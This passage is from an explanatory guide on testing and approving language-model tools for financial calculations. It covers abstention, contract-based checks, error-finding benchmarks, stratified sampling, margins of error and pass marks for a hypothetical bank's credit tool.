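| No checks | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80.0% | 0 |
| Moderate | 70 | 65 | 5 | 92.9% | 30 |
| Strict | 40 | 39 | 1 | 97.5% | 60 |

The moderate setting avoids 15 wrong answers but leaves 30 questions unanswered, 15 of which the tool would have answered correctly. If a person's time costs $20 per question, answering those 30 by hand costs $600, which is worth it if a wrong answer costs more than $40 on average. Going from moderate to strict costs another $600 and avoids only four more wrong answers, so it is worth it only if a wrong answer costs more than $150 on average.

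Selective accuracy alone can make a very cautious tool look better than it is. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing methods at the same coverage.

### Written conditions for each formula

Some questions can't be answered as asked, because a figure is missing or the question has more than one meaning. VerifiQuant, released in November 2026, tries to catch these before calculating anything. Each formula has a *contract*, which states when the formula applies, which inputs it needs, what values are plausible and which conventions the user must choose. For example, the contract for a loan rejects an interest rate of 6, because the code needs 6% entered as 0.06.

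The system works in stages:

1. Software finds the four contracts that best match the question, and a language model picks one or declines.
2. The model fills in the inputs from the text.
3. Software checks that no input is missing and that the values are within the contract's limits.
4. The model decides whether the question leaves any convention open, such as whether payments fall at the start or end of a period.
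5. If everything passes, the contract's own code calculates the answer.

Ko and colleagues compared this with a system called R-PAL, which used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and received the same four contracts. R-PAL wrote and ran its own program, with no checks. A third system, R-PAL+, also had a description of the checks in its prompt. The researchers then altered sound questions to make 80 that should not get a plain numerical answer, 20 for each type of problem. These are the percentages that got one anyway:

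| Problem | R-PAL | R-PAL+ | VerifiQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible value | 90 | 30 | 8.3 |
| Convention left open | 95 | 80 | 21.7 |
| Missing input | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Request outside the task | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| **All** | **48.8** | **27.5** | **10.4** |

In one question, the researchers changed a share's previous price to $2.50. R-PAL and R-PAL+ both returned a weekly gain of 6,500%, but VerifiQuant stopped because its contract flags any price change above 200%. VerifiQuant's 10% for missing inputs comes from two faulty questions, which it could answer correctly with a standard default.

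VerifiQuant's checks led it to answer fewer of the 250 unaltered questions without reducing errors. R-PAL answered 99.2% of the questions and got 96.8% of all 250 right, with six wrong answers. VerifiQuant answered 84.0% and got 81.2% of all 250 right, with seven wrong answers.

Most of the benefit seems to come from considering written conditions one at a time. When the model read the same conditions in stages and judged them itself instead of running contract code, it gave a number on only 8.8% of the altered questions. But it answered only 74.8% of the sound questions, mostly because many of its programs failed to run.

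The altered questions favoured VerifiQuant, since the researchers made them by breaking rules in its contracts. They also tried 80 questions written without reference to the contracts. Five people with financial training judged that 46 of these should not be answered with a number. R-PAL gave a number for 26 of those, R-PAL+ for six and VerifiQuant for four. R-PAL also answered all 34 answerable questions correctly, but VerifiQuant answered only seven of them because it usually had no suitable contract.

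On 199 questions whose formulas the researchers had left out of the library, VerifiQuant declined to answer 88.9% of the time but still gave about eight wrong answers, nearly as many as R-PAL's nine. It answered 7.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 95.0% for R-PAL. VerifiQuant therefore best suits a firm that repeats a limited set of calculations. Like other formulas written in advance, a contract doesn't check that an input came from the right place.

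### Assumptions that the question leaves out

Missing assumptions are harder to spot than missing figures. If a machine costs 100 and lasts five years, its first-year depreciation is 20 under the straight-line method and 40 under the double-declining-balance method. As with free cash flow, a question about depreciation that doesn't name the method looks complete but has no single answer.

*RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exam-style questions in English and Chinese after removing conditions such as the valuation method, the accounting standard or the terms of a contract. The set has 2,020 questions, including the originals. One original question states that a bond's yield will fall by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points). The revised version omits that number and asks how large the fall will be, with four choices. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 and reported a confidence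 of 85.

Dai and colleagues report that performance consistently drops when conditions are missing, but their scores don't show a consistent drop. GPT-5.2 fell from 83.80% on the original English questions to 79.23% on the revised ones, while gpt-oss-120b rose from 78.42% to 89.10%. The two sets also contain different numbers of questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The bond example shows that a model can guess confidently, but the scores don't measure how often models do so.

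### How well models find errors in statements

A second model could review the first one's work, but models have a mixed record at finding errors. In the main FinVerBench experiment, 14 models examined 43 correct sets of statements and 62 with one planted error each. Nine of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged at least 95% of the correct sets as containing errors.

The models' arithmetic was often right. GPT-4.1, for example, correctly added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, but flagged an error because the statement listed current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified statement had left out the other current assets that made up the difference. The prompt may have encouraged these false alarms by listing simple sums to check, so better instructions could lower the false-alarm rates.

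Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors without a false alarm. But some planted figures had telltale decimals, and when the researchers rounded those figures, the model caught only 79.0% of the errors.

*FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real filings that had broken known XBRL rules. GPT-4o correctly classified 91.8% of errors in how items were related, but it was told that an error existed and given three choices. No model identified a wrongly tagged item in more than 13% of cases. The best score for extracting a reported value and recalculating the correct one was 13.86%. These were older models limited to 512 tokens per answer, and many failures were formatting errors. The model with the best recalculation score used the wrong format in 71% of its answers.

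*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,123 errors planted in 973 mainly Chinese financial documents. GPT-4o, the best model tested, found 57% of the reasoning errors, such as a growth rate in the text that contradicted a table. Only 28% of the reasoning errors it reported were real and correctly labelled. Scores were much lower on long documents such as prospectuses. GPT-4o also helped create and filter the errors, which may have favoured it. The models tested are now old, and the documents don't include balance sheets or income statements.

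### Using one model to check another

A second model asked to check answers can accept wrong ones and reject correct ones. Guan and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, judge 357 answers from financial agents. It accepted 155 of the 167 correct answers but also 120 of the 190 wrong ones. On the questions from VeriFin, the same model rejected 247 correct answers, about half of the correct ones.

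FinVerify uses the model only to identify the figures, periods, units and supporting quotations. Software discards any quotation that isn't in the evidence, and fixed rules then accept the answer, reject it or abstain. On the same 357 answers, FinVerify accepted only 21 wrong ones, but also only 69 correct ones, for a total of 90 (25%). The paper reports coverage of 81.2% because it counts rejections as decisions.

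The comparison favours FinVerify because its software could read filing tables that the judge couldn't see. Guan and colleagues also designed FinVerify's checks around the errors in these same answers. A stronger judge with the same evidence might do much better.

Still, a reviewing model is more useful if it has to give an answer that software or a person can verify. For example, if it is asked which months a figure covers, its answer can be checked against the filing. If it is only asked whether the calculation is correct, it may repeat the first model's assumption, especially if both are the same model.

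### What a human reviewer can catch

People miss errors too. In tests by He and colleagues, financial experts found 61% of general errors, such as impossible dates, and 44% of reasoning errors. The experts raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-4o, and about 85% of the reasoning errors they reported were real.

Those experts had to search whole documents for errors. Reviewing a single calculation is easier if the tool shows the formula and each operand's cell, period and unit. In the third-quarter example, a reviewer who sees only "10%" has little reason to object, but one who also sees "36 ÷ 360, nine months to September" can spot that the tool used the wrong period without redoing the calculation.

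## Building a test that represents the intended use

A model's score on a public test measures its performance on that test's questions, which may differ greatly from those a firm will ask. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) have validated language-model systems for financial institutions. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, they treat public tests as samples of familiar tasks and recommend that each institution also build a test from its own documents and workflows.

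A hypothetical bank wants to test a tool for its credit analysts, who judge whether companies can repay their loans. The tool computes growth rates and leverage ratios (debt relative to earnings or equity) from 10-K filings. The bank's figures are also invented, but the calculations apply to any tool of this kind.

### Which questions and which filings

The bank first has to decide what its score should measure. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The bank needs to estimate generalized accuracy, because its analysts will ask about filings that don't exist yet. That estimate has a wider margin of error than one of benchmark accuracy, since it also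 depends on which questions the tester happened to choose.

The population here is every leverage and growth question that the analysts will ask over the next year about the latest 10-Ks of the bank's 800 US corporate borrowers. It excludes quarterly reports. It also excludes banks and insurers, because debt to EBITDA means little for them. If the analysts later use the tool on any of these, the score won't apply.

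The bank can draw companies at random from its list of borrowers. It can sort 500 past requests from analysts by type to learn how common each kind of question is. Past requests may understate how common hard questions are if analysts used to work those out themselves, so the bank should also look at the ratios in finished credit reports.

### A grid of strata

A stratum is a group of test questions that share a feature and that the tester scores separately. The credit tool needs six features:

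| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Operation type | One-year growth; growth over several years; ratio; change in a ratio |
| Number of steps | 1–2; 3–5; 6 or more |
| Statements involved | One; several; several plus the notes |
| Units and periods | Ordinary; difficult (mixed units, restated figures, a changed year-end) |
| Filing format | Web page; PDF |
| Answerable | Yes; no |

One example is a question about a company's ratio of debt to EBITDA. The balance sheet shows short-term debt of 150 and long-term debt of 1,250, and a note gives finance leases of 100, so total debt is 1,500. The income statement shows operating income of 400, and the cash flow statement shows depreciation and amortisation of 100, so EBITDA is 500 and the ratio is 3.0. The calculation takes three additions and a division, so the grid classifies the question as a ratio with 3–5 steps that needs several statements plus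 the notes.

Putting 30 questions in each of the grid's 288 cells would require 8,640 questions, and many cells are impossible or rarely occur. The bank can instead combine the cells into a few main strata and set a minimum number of questions for the other features, such as 100 questions on PDFs.

Question writers should record these features as they write each question. The question generator from Larsen and colleagues automatically stores each question's depth, its full expression and the cells it uses. *Show Your Work* (2026), a test of small models on SEC filings, divides its questions more simply, into eight groups of 125. One group tests whether models confuse quarterly figures with year-to-date figures, and another contains unanswerable questions. Equal groups make weak spots easy to see, but a plain average across them does not reflect the mix of questions in actual work.

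### Filling the rare cells and weighting them back

In a purely random sample of 800 questions, only about 16 would be unanswerable if such questions make up 2% of use. The bank therefore adds rare questions on purpose and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the tool gets these results, where "right" for an unanswerable question means declining for a valid reason:

| Stratum | Share of expected use | Test questions | Right | Accuracy |
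|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one statement | 60% | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Ordinary, several statements | 25% | 200 | 188 | 94% |
| Growth over several years | 8% | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Difficult units or periods | 5% | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Unanswerable | 2% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The tool got 699 of the 800 questions right, or 87.4%, but the test contains far more hard questions than analysts will ask. Weighting each stratum by its expected use, as with the FinQA scores earlier, gives:

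**0.60 × 98 + 0.25 × 94 + 0.08 × 90 + 0.05 × 80 + 0.02 × 60 = 94.7%**

If the questions are independent, the margin of error is 1.5 points either way, almost the same as for a purely random sample of 800. But the bank learns much more about the rare cases. With 60 right out of 100 unanswerable questions, the true rate probably lies between 50% and 69%, whereas with 10 right out of 16, the range would be 39% to 82%.

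The weights are estimates too. If questions needing several statements turn out to be 45% of use, and those needing one statement only 40%, the weighted score drops to 93.9%. Ignoring the weights can cause a larger error. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software projects of very different sizes. Choosing projects with equal probability lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of the error.

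The bank also has to report each stratum separately, because the weighted score hides failures in the small ones. If the tool had answered all 100 unanswerable questions with a number, its weighted score would have fallen by only 1.2 points.

Comparing tools on many strata makes false alarms more likely. If a tester compares two equally good tools on 20 separate strata, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, at least one stratum will show a "significant" difference 64% of the time. The software package described in *evalci* (2026) corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons.

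### How many questions

For a tool that is right about 95% of the time, the number of independent questions that gives a margin of error of 2 points is:

**1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 457**

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many questions, or about 1,825.

For rare but serious errors, such as confusing thousands with millions, the bank may want evidence that the error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 299 independent cases would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so 299 cases without an error support a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. If one error occurs, the same conclusion requires 473 cases in total. The bank should decide before the test whether to allow one error. A good tool can easily fail a test that allows none. With a true error rate of 0.5%, it would complete 299 cases without an error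 only 22% of the time.

The usual formula for a margin of error is unreliable in small strata. If a tool gets 30 out of 30 questions right, the formula gives 100% with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives a range from 89% to 100%. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared such methods on simulated test results. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with smaller samples they contained it even less often. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

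### Several questions from one filing

These sample sizes are for independent questions, but the tool's answers to questions about the same filing tend to be right or wrong together, for example when they all depend on a unit that the tool has misread.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ. At zero, two questions from one filing are no more alike in their results than two from different filings, and at one they always succeed or fail together. With *m* questions per filing, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

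**Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

With ten questions per filing and a correlation (ρ) of 0.2 between results from the same filing, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. A test of 457 such questions is about as precise as one with 163 independent questions, and its margin of error is 3.3 points instead of 2.

Using a new filing for every question avoids the problem but costs more time. Suppose a preparer needs 40 minutes to get to know a filing and 10 minutes for each question. These designs all give a margin of 2 points:

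| Questions per filing | Design effect | Questions | Filings | Hours per preparer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 457 | 457 | 381 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 550 | 275 | 275 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 732 | 183 | 244 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1,280 | 128 | 299 |

Asking four questions per filing costs the least. The bank would need 200 filings for its 800 questions, and the margin of error on its weighted score of 94.7% would become about 1.9 points. It should use one filing per company, because a company usually keeps the same layout and terminology from year to year. It should also ask no more than one unanswerable question about each filing, so that the results on the 100 unanswerable questions are close to independent.

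The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and measured values for other kinds of test vary widely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared margins of error with and without a correction for related questions. The corrected margin was three times as large on one reading test but only 10% larger on another. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.74 among school maths problems made from the same template, and about 0.04 among coding tasks from the same project.

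A pilot can give a better estimate of ρ. Qiu used 15 groups of related maths problems to predict how much the spread of scores would grow if 100 problems came from 10 templates instead of 100 templates. The typical prediction was a factor of 3.49 and the measured factor was 3.52, although individual pilots were off by up to 16%. On the coding tasks, results from ten earlier systems predicted the spread for a typical new one about as well. A bank that has already run other models on its questions can therefore estimate ρ from those results without running a pilot.

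Adding more questions from the same few filings is a poor way to improve a test. The usual way to account for questions that share a source is to calculate the margin of error from the differences between sources, but this needs enough sources. In Qiu's maths experiment, where the sources were templates, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates and 85% with ten.

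### From single figures to whole reports

An analyst may need every figure in a credit report to be right. If a report has 40 figures and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, about 45% of reports (0.98⁴⁰) will be entirely right. For 95% of reports to be entirely right, each figure would have to be right 99.87% of the time, or about one error in 780 figures.

Errors that cluster in a few reports change this result. Suppose that in 100 reports, ten have eight wrong figures each and the other 90 have none. The accuracy per figure is still 98%, but 90% of the reports are entirely right. The bank can't calculate one measure from the other, so it should also score some complete reports. If 54 of 60 reports are entirely right, the true rate probably lies between 80% and 95%.

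### Comparing original and altered questions

To see whether a perturbation matters, the bank asks each question in its original and altered forms and compares the two results question by question. Suppose it does this for 400 questions, changing only the layout:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 364 | 16 |
| **Original wrong** | 4 | 16 |

Accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. Only the 20 questions whose result changed are evidence about the difference, and of these, 16 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. If the new layout had no effect, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.2% of the time. The fall is probably real, with a range of 0.8 to 5.2 points. If the bank had used 400 different questions for the altered version, the same scores would have given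 a range from −0.4 to 6.4 points, which includes no change.

According to Miller's formula, a test needs about 430 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 3 points if results change on 5% of the questions. The same method works for comparing two tools or two versions of one tool.

The altered questions need checking as well. When Shi and colleagues had ten experts review those in TrustDABench, about 14% failed. Questions meant to be unanswerable are especially easy to write incorrectly. For example, deleting a company's total revenue doesn't make a question about revenue growth unanswerable if a note still lists revenue for every division.

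If some questions have more altered versions than others, the tester should average the results within each question before averaging across questions, as Shi and colleagues do in one of their measures. Otherwise the questions with the most versions count for more in the overall result.

Versions of the same question aren't independent, and neither are questions from the same filing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore *resamples* whole questions instead of single versions. The bank should resample whole companies. A program draws 200 companies at random from the 200 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. After repeating this several thousand times, the middle 95% of the results give the range. The same paper compares two sets of answers from an unchanged model, which shows how large a difference chance alone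 can produce.

### Repeated runs

A test that runs each of 800 questions three times is still a test of 800 questions, not 2,400. Its margin of error should be calculated from 800 values, each the average of the three results for one question.

The more consistent the tool is, the less the extra runs help. Suppose the correlation between two runs of the same question is 0.6. Running 457 independent questions three times each would reduce the margin from 2 points to 1.7, while running three times as many questions once would reduce it to 1.2. But extra runs take only computing time, while new questions also need new reference answers.

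Repeated runs help more when comparing two tools on the same questions, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out and much of the remaining noise comes from models answering the same question differently from run to run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with 164 coding questions and models that get about half of them right. Two models tested on different questions would have to differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant. Using the same questions lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

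The bank should test the tool with the settings that analysts will use. Miller advises against making a model's answers less random just to reduce noise in a test, because this can also change its average score. The bank can report the share of questions that the tool got right in all three runs alongside the average.

If a language model does the scoring, its choices add noise too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring this noise made standard errors 53% to 70% too small. Its examples concerned safety and political ideology, where scoring involves more judgement than comparing two numbers. Scoring ratios with a numerical rule avoids most of the problem.

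### Preparing the reference answers

The bank can prepare its reference answers in four steps:

1. A senior analyst writes down the definition of each measure, including which leases count as debt.
2. Two preparers answer every question separately from the filing, without seeing the tool's answer. They record each operand with its page, period and unit, as well as the formula.
3. Software compares both the answers and the operands.
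4. A third person settles the differences, and can also reword a question, accept two answers or drop the question.

If each preparer is wrong on 5% of questions, independently of the other, exactly one of them will be wrong on 9.5%, or 76 of 800 questions. Comparing their answers reveals all of these. Both will be wrong on 0.25%, or two questions.

But real preparers share habits, so they will make the same mistake more often than that. In the debt example, suppose the company also has operating leases of 250. If the definition doesn't mention them and both preparers add them to debt, both will get a ratio of 3.5 instead of 3.0, and comparing their answers won't reveal the mistake.

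Having experts check a sample of the answers costs less than preparing every answer twice. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), which tests whether models can find evidence in financial documents in several languages, used software to prepare the answers and had two experts independently review 10% of them. The experts corrected 1.3% of the items in one task and 2.1% in another, which changed models' scores on the reviewed items by at most 1.4 points. Those tasks mostly involved identifying reported facts, so answers that depend on a formula may contain more mistakes.

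Another way to find mistakes in the test is to recheck every answer that a model gets "wrong". Spörer did this with several models before his main test and corrected the reference answers that were wrong. In *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, a review of 100 apparent errors on FinQA traced seven to the reference answer or the question. But such a review can only raise the score of the model whose answers prompted it, and it misses cases where the model and the reference made the same mistake. The bank should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers that matched the reference.

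### What tagged filing data can add

The XBRL tags in US filings are a third source for many operands. The SEC's *Financial Statement Data Sets* contain the tagged numbers from companies' main financial statements and each company's industry code, which helps in choosing a balanced sample.

The SEC doesn't guarantee that the data are accurate. XBRL US (2025) published an SEC notice about a company that reported the market value of its publicly held shares as $78 million in its filing but tagged it as $78. Other companies attached the wrong date to the same item. The SEC's *Office of Data Standards and Innovation Staff Observations, Guidance, and Trends* (2024) also lists reminders about negative values and about companies changing the tag for the same item from one period to the next.

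The data sets also leave out the notes, which contained the finance leases in the bank's example. According to the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), companies can create their own tags when the standard list has nothing suitable. *FinVerBench* started with 50 companies and dropped seven, mostly financial groups, because their tags weren't standard or important items were missing. A test built only from cleanly tagged companies would probably be too easy.

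XBRL tags are therefore most useful as a check on the preparers. If a tag differs from a preparer's answer, someone looks at the report page. If the tool reads XBRL data, the reference answers must come from the page, or the tool and the reference could share a tagging error.

### Filings the model has not seen

Filings published after a model's training data ends avoid most of the memory problem. *Show Your Work* used the latest annual and quarterly reports that 45 large companies had filed by 15 November 2026, and 89 of the 90 reports dated from that year. New filings also have real layouts, notes and restatements that an invented table may lack.

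A 10-K filed after a model's training cutoff still repeats figures from earlier years, so a growth question may combine a new number with one from the model's training data. These filings may also be unrepresentative. Most US companies have a December year-end and file their 10-Ks early in the year, so a tester who needs filings from after September will find mostly companies with other year-ends.

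A tool that can search the web needs a further restriction, because it could find an analyst's article containing the answer. *FinTradeBench* (Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) attaches a cut-off date to each question and withholds any evidence published after it. A bank can do the same, or switch off outside search if analysts will use the tool without it.

The final test questions must also stay secret from the people improving the tool. Once the bank shows a failed question to the supplier, that question belongs in the development set. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST started a testing programme in July 2026 that uses data developers can't see. Outside experts can contribute test sets, and NIST runs leading models on them. The results would help a bank choose a model, but the bank would still need to test the search system and formulas in its own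 tool.

The bank should divide the development set and the final test by company, so that no company appears in both. Qiu's first split allowed a similar overlap. He separated his maths templates within each level of difficulty, but the levels shared the same original questions, so most of the pilot's questions also appeared in the data meant for checking it. The overlap hardly affected his main result, but in a test of filings it would let developers tune the tool to a company's layout and then test it on the same company.

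### Questions generated by a program

Generating questions with a program is the easiest way to fill rare cells, such as growth across a change of year-end.

An error in a template carries over to every question made from it. Reviewers for *FinChain* checked each template's code for mistakes such as using simple interest instead of compound interest. Agrawal and colleagues expanded 150 expert-written questions to 1,400, then relied mainly on 400 that an expert had reviewed one by one.

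Generating a large number of questions can also make a score look more precise than it is. In Qiu's experiment, the score on 100 maths problems typically varied by 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when they all came from ten templates. With a ρ of 0.74, the design effect for ten questions per template is 7.7, so those 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. The bank therefore needs many templates, with a few questions from each.

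The main weakness of generated tests is their lack of realism. Their tables are usually tidier than real ones, and their questions reflect the wording and assumptions about what analysts ask that were built into the generator. Hall and colleagues instead used XBRL tags to build questions from real filings. The questions cover 15 measures, and the researchers removed the reported result from the evidence so that the model had to compute it.

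### The test plan

With two preparers, the main sample takes about 530 hours of work, plus time to settle disagreements. A bank that can accept a margin of about 4 points needs only a quarter as many questions and filings, but its rare strata would be too small to judge separately. Running the tool costs less than the preparers' work. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $4.83 per question on Vals AI's Finance Agent test, and at that price the 3,600 runs below would cost about $17,400.

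| Part of the test | Plan for the credit tool |
|---|---|
| Population | Leverage and growth questions on the latest 10-Ks of 800 borrowers |
| Main sample | 800 questions, four on each of 200 companies, with extra questions in rare strata |
| Weights | Expected use, from 500 past requests and finished credit reports |
| Filings | Published after the model's training data ends where possible; no company also used in development |
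| Reference answers | Written definitions, two preparers, a third person for disagreements, XBRL as a check |
| Altered questions | 400 pairs, two per company, with each altered version checked by a person |
| Runs | Three of each original and altered question, at the settings analysts will use (3,600 runs) |
| Generated questions | 300 from 100 reviewed templates, reported separately |
| Whole reports | 60 credit reports that analysts have already prepared and checked |
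| Results to report | Weighted accuracy, accuracy in each stratum, change under perturbation, share of reports entirely right |
| Margins of error | Resampling by company; Wilson intervals for small strata with one question per company |
| Expected precision | About 2 points on weighted accuracy; no serious errors at 200 companies would support a rate below 1.5% |

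## Setting the pass mark and approving a tool for use

The bank's test measures roughly how often its credit tool is wrong. The acceptable error rate depends on what happens to a wrong figure, so each use needs its own pass mark. The bank should write down the pass marks before it sees the results.

### What a wrong figure costs

The same tool might serve three purposes:

- **A draft that an analyst checks.** The analyst catches some errors, and the rest stay in an internal document that colleagues may still question.
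- **A figure that enters an investment model.** Nobody may look at it again, and the model carries it into forecasts and a valuation.
- **A figure that enters a published report.** Several people usually review it, but if an error gets through, investors may act on it before the company corrects it.

Suppose the bank will accept an expected loss of $5 per figure. The highest error rate it can allow is then:

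**Accepted loss ÷ (share of errors that later checks miss × cost of a missed error)**

With invented costs, the limits differ by a factor of 250:

| Use | Errors missed later | Cost of a missed error | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked draft | 40% | $200 | 6.25% |
| Investment model | 80% | $2,000 | 0.31% |
| Published report | 20% | $100,000 | 0.025% |

The credit tool's weighted accuracy was 94.7%, an error rate of 5.3%. That is below the limit for drafts, but with a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points, the true rate could be as high as 7.2%. A cautious bank would compare 7.2% with the limit and withhold general approval.

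Testing alone can't show that a tool meets the stricter limits. Even if the tool made no errors, the bank would need about 960 independent cases to support an error rate below 0.31%, and about 12,000 for one below 0.025%. A company that publishes the tool's figures therefore has to recalculate each one separately, however well the tool did in its test.

### When a small error is material

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) tells companies and auditors to treat an error in financial statements as material if a reasonable person relying on the report would probably consider it important. Many companies had treated anything below 5% as immaterial. The SEC's staff accept that threshold as a first step but not as the whole analysis. In their opening example, errors inflate a company's net income by 4%, and the staff say that being under 5% does not by itself make the errors immaterial.

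A small error can matter if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, conceals that a company missed analysts' forecasts, or affects whether the company complies with its loan covenants. The staff also ask whether the item can be measured precisely. A ratio of two reported figures can be calculated precisely, so a small error in the ratio is harder to excuse than a small error in an estimate.

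The bank can apply the bulletin's reasoning here, although the bulletin isn't about testing software. Suppose a borrower's debt must not exceed 3.5 times its EBITDA. With debt of 1,780 and EBITDA of 500, the ratio is 3.56 and the borrower is in breach. The tool omits finance leases of 50 from the debt, calculates 1,730 ÷ 500 = 3.46, and shows the borrower within the limit.

That error is only 2.8%. If the other 99 ratios in the test are exact, the mean error is 0.028%. A second tool that is 1% off on all 100 ratios has a mean error about 36 times as large, but it may not change any conclusions if no borrower's ratio is within about 1% of its limit.

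An understatement of 2.8% hides a breach only when the true ratio is between 3.5 and 3.6. If 12 of the bank's 800 borrowers (1.5%) are in that range, the same error would hide their breaches. The bank can check every error from the test against its loan book in this way, even if no test company is near its limit.

### Limits by stratum and severity

The bank should apply the 6.25% limit to each stratum as well as to the weighted score. Its 800 questions can be arranged so that no company supplies more than one question to a stratum, which keeps the results within each stratum close to independent. The fourth column gives the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval:

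| Stratum | Wrong | Error rate | Could be as high as | Decision for checked drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one statement | 4 of 200 | 2% | 5.0% | Approve |
| Ordinary, several statements | 12 of 200 | 6% | 10.2% | Test more questions |
| Growth over several years | 15 of 150 | 10% | 15.8% | Supply the formula and retest |
| Difficult units or periods | 30 of 150 | 20% | 27.1% | Leave to analysts |
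| Unanswerable | 40 of 100 | 40% | 49.8% | Add checks that make the tool abstain |

Partial approval works only if someone can tell which stratum a question belongs to before the tool answers it. Questions about growth over several years are easy to recognise, but an unanswerable question can look just like an ordinary one. Even if all the unanswerable questions were mixed in with the approved ones, the error rate would be (0.60 × 2% + 0.02 × 40%) ÷ 0.62 = 3.2%, still within the limit.

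The bank also needs limits by severity:

| Severity | Meaning | Limit for checked drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The analyst can correct it at a glance, such as a rounding difference | 5% |
| Serious | Someone has to redo the calculation, but the conclusion about the borrower stands | 3% |
| Critical | It hides a covenant breach, turns a loss into a profit, or is wrong by a factor of a thousand | None at the 200 test companies |

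Suppose one tool makes 40 errors on the 800 questions, all minor, and another makes 16, four of them critical. The second tool is more accurate, at 98% against 95%, but only the first passes.

The bank also has to decide how to count abstentions and warnings. Ko and colleagues use a *silent-wrong rate*, the share of all questions on which a system gives a wrong number. Abstentions don't count as errors, but wrong numbers with a warning do. VerifiQuant's rate on the unaltered questions was 2.8%, and would have been 1.6% if wrong numbers with warnings had not counted. The higher figure is the right one for an investment model, because a spreadsheet that imports a number will calculate with it whether or not it came with a warning.

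### A reliability score with its own pass mark

Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, proposes a ready-made pass mark for written work such as company profiles and tables of bond terms. Ahuja works in investment banking and published the paper as an independent researcher. Reviewers score each piece of work from 0 to 5 on seven qualities:

- factual accuracy
- whether claims can be traced to a source
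- consistency of the numbers
- completeness
- absence of unsupported claims
- usefulness for a decision
- ease of checking

For high-stakes work, the recommended pass mark is an average of at least 4.0, with no quality scoring below 3. The second condition is essential because a report that scores 0 for its numbers and 5 for everything else would otherwise pass with an average of 4.29.

The evidence consists of 104 pieces of work by four models, scored by four language models and no people. The average scores were 4.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.30 for Claude Opus 4.7, 4.09 for GPT-5.5 and 3.15 for the older Llama 3.3 70B. As a judge, GPT-5.5 gave scores about 0.7 points lower on average than Sonnet did. GPT-5.5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings of the 20 combinations of model and task were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

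The paper doesn't apply its own pass mark consistently. On company profiles, both Claude models averaged at least 4.0 but failed on usefulness, with a score of 2.67. Ahuja still calls those profiles acceptable with adjustments. The averages also imply that each model had only three profiles scored.

The models saw at most 6,000 tokens of each document and had no tools, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a system that searches whole filings and runs code would perform. The seven qualities make a useful checklist for reviewing a written report, but the study doesn't show that work scoring above 4.0 contains fewer costly errors. Ahuja suggests recording which work reviewers accept or reject, and using those decisions to set the weight of each quality.

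### Approving the whole system

The tool that the bank approves includes a search system, prompts, calculation functions and a source of filings as well as a language model. In their July 2026 paper, Payzun and colleagues argue that a benchmark score for the model can't justify approving all of this. They recommend collecting evidence in five areas, which the bank could apply to its credit tool as follows:

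| Area | Questions about the credit tool |
|---|---|
| Data | Does the collection include every borrower's latest 10-K, and does it mark reports that a company has since amended? |
| Model design | Do the search method and formulas suit leverage questions, and has someone written down their limits? |
| Performance | How accurate is it in each stratum, and what were its worst errors? |
| Use and governance | Who may use it, who signs off its figures, and which changes require a new test? |
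| IT architecture and implementation | What happens if the source of filings is unavailable or the model is too slow at a busy time? |

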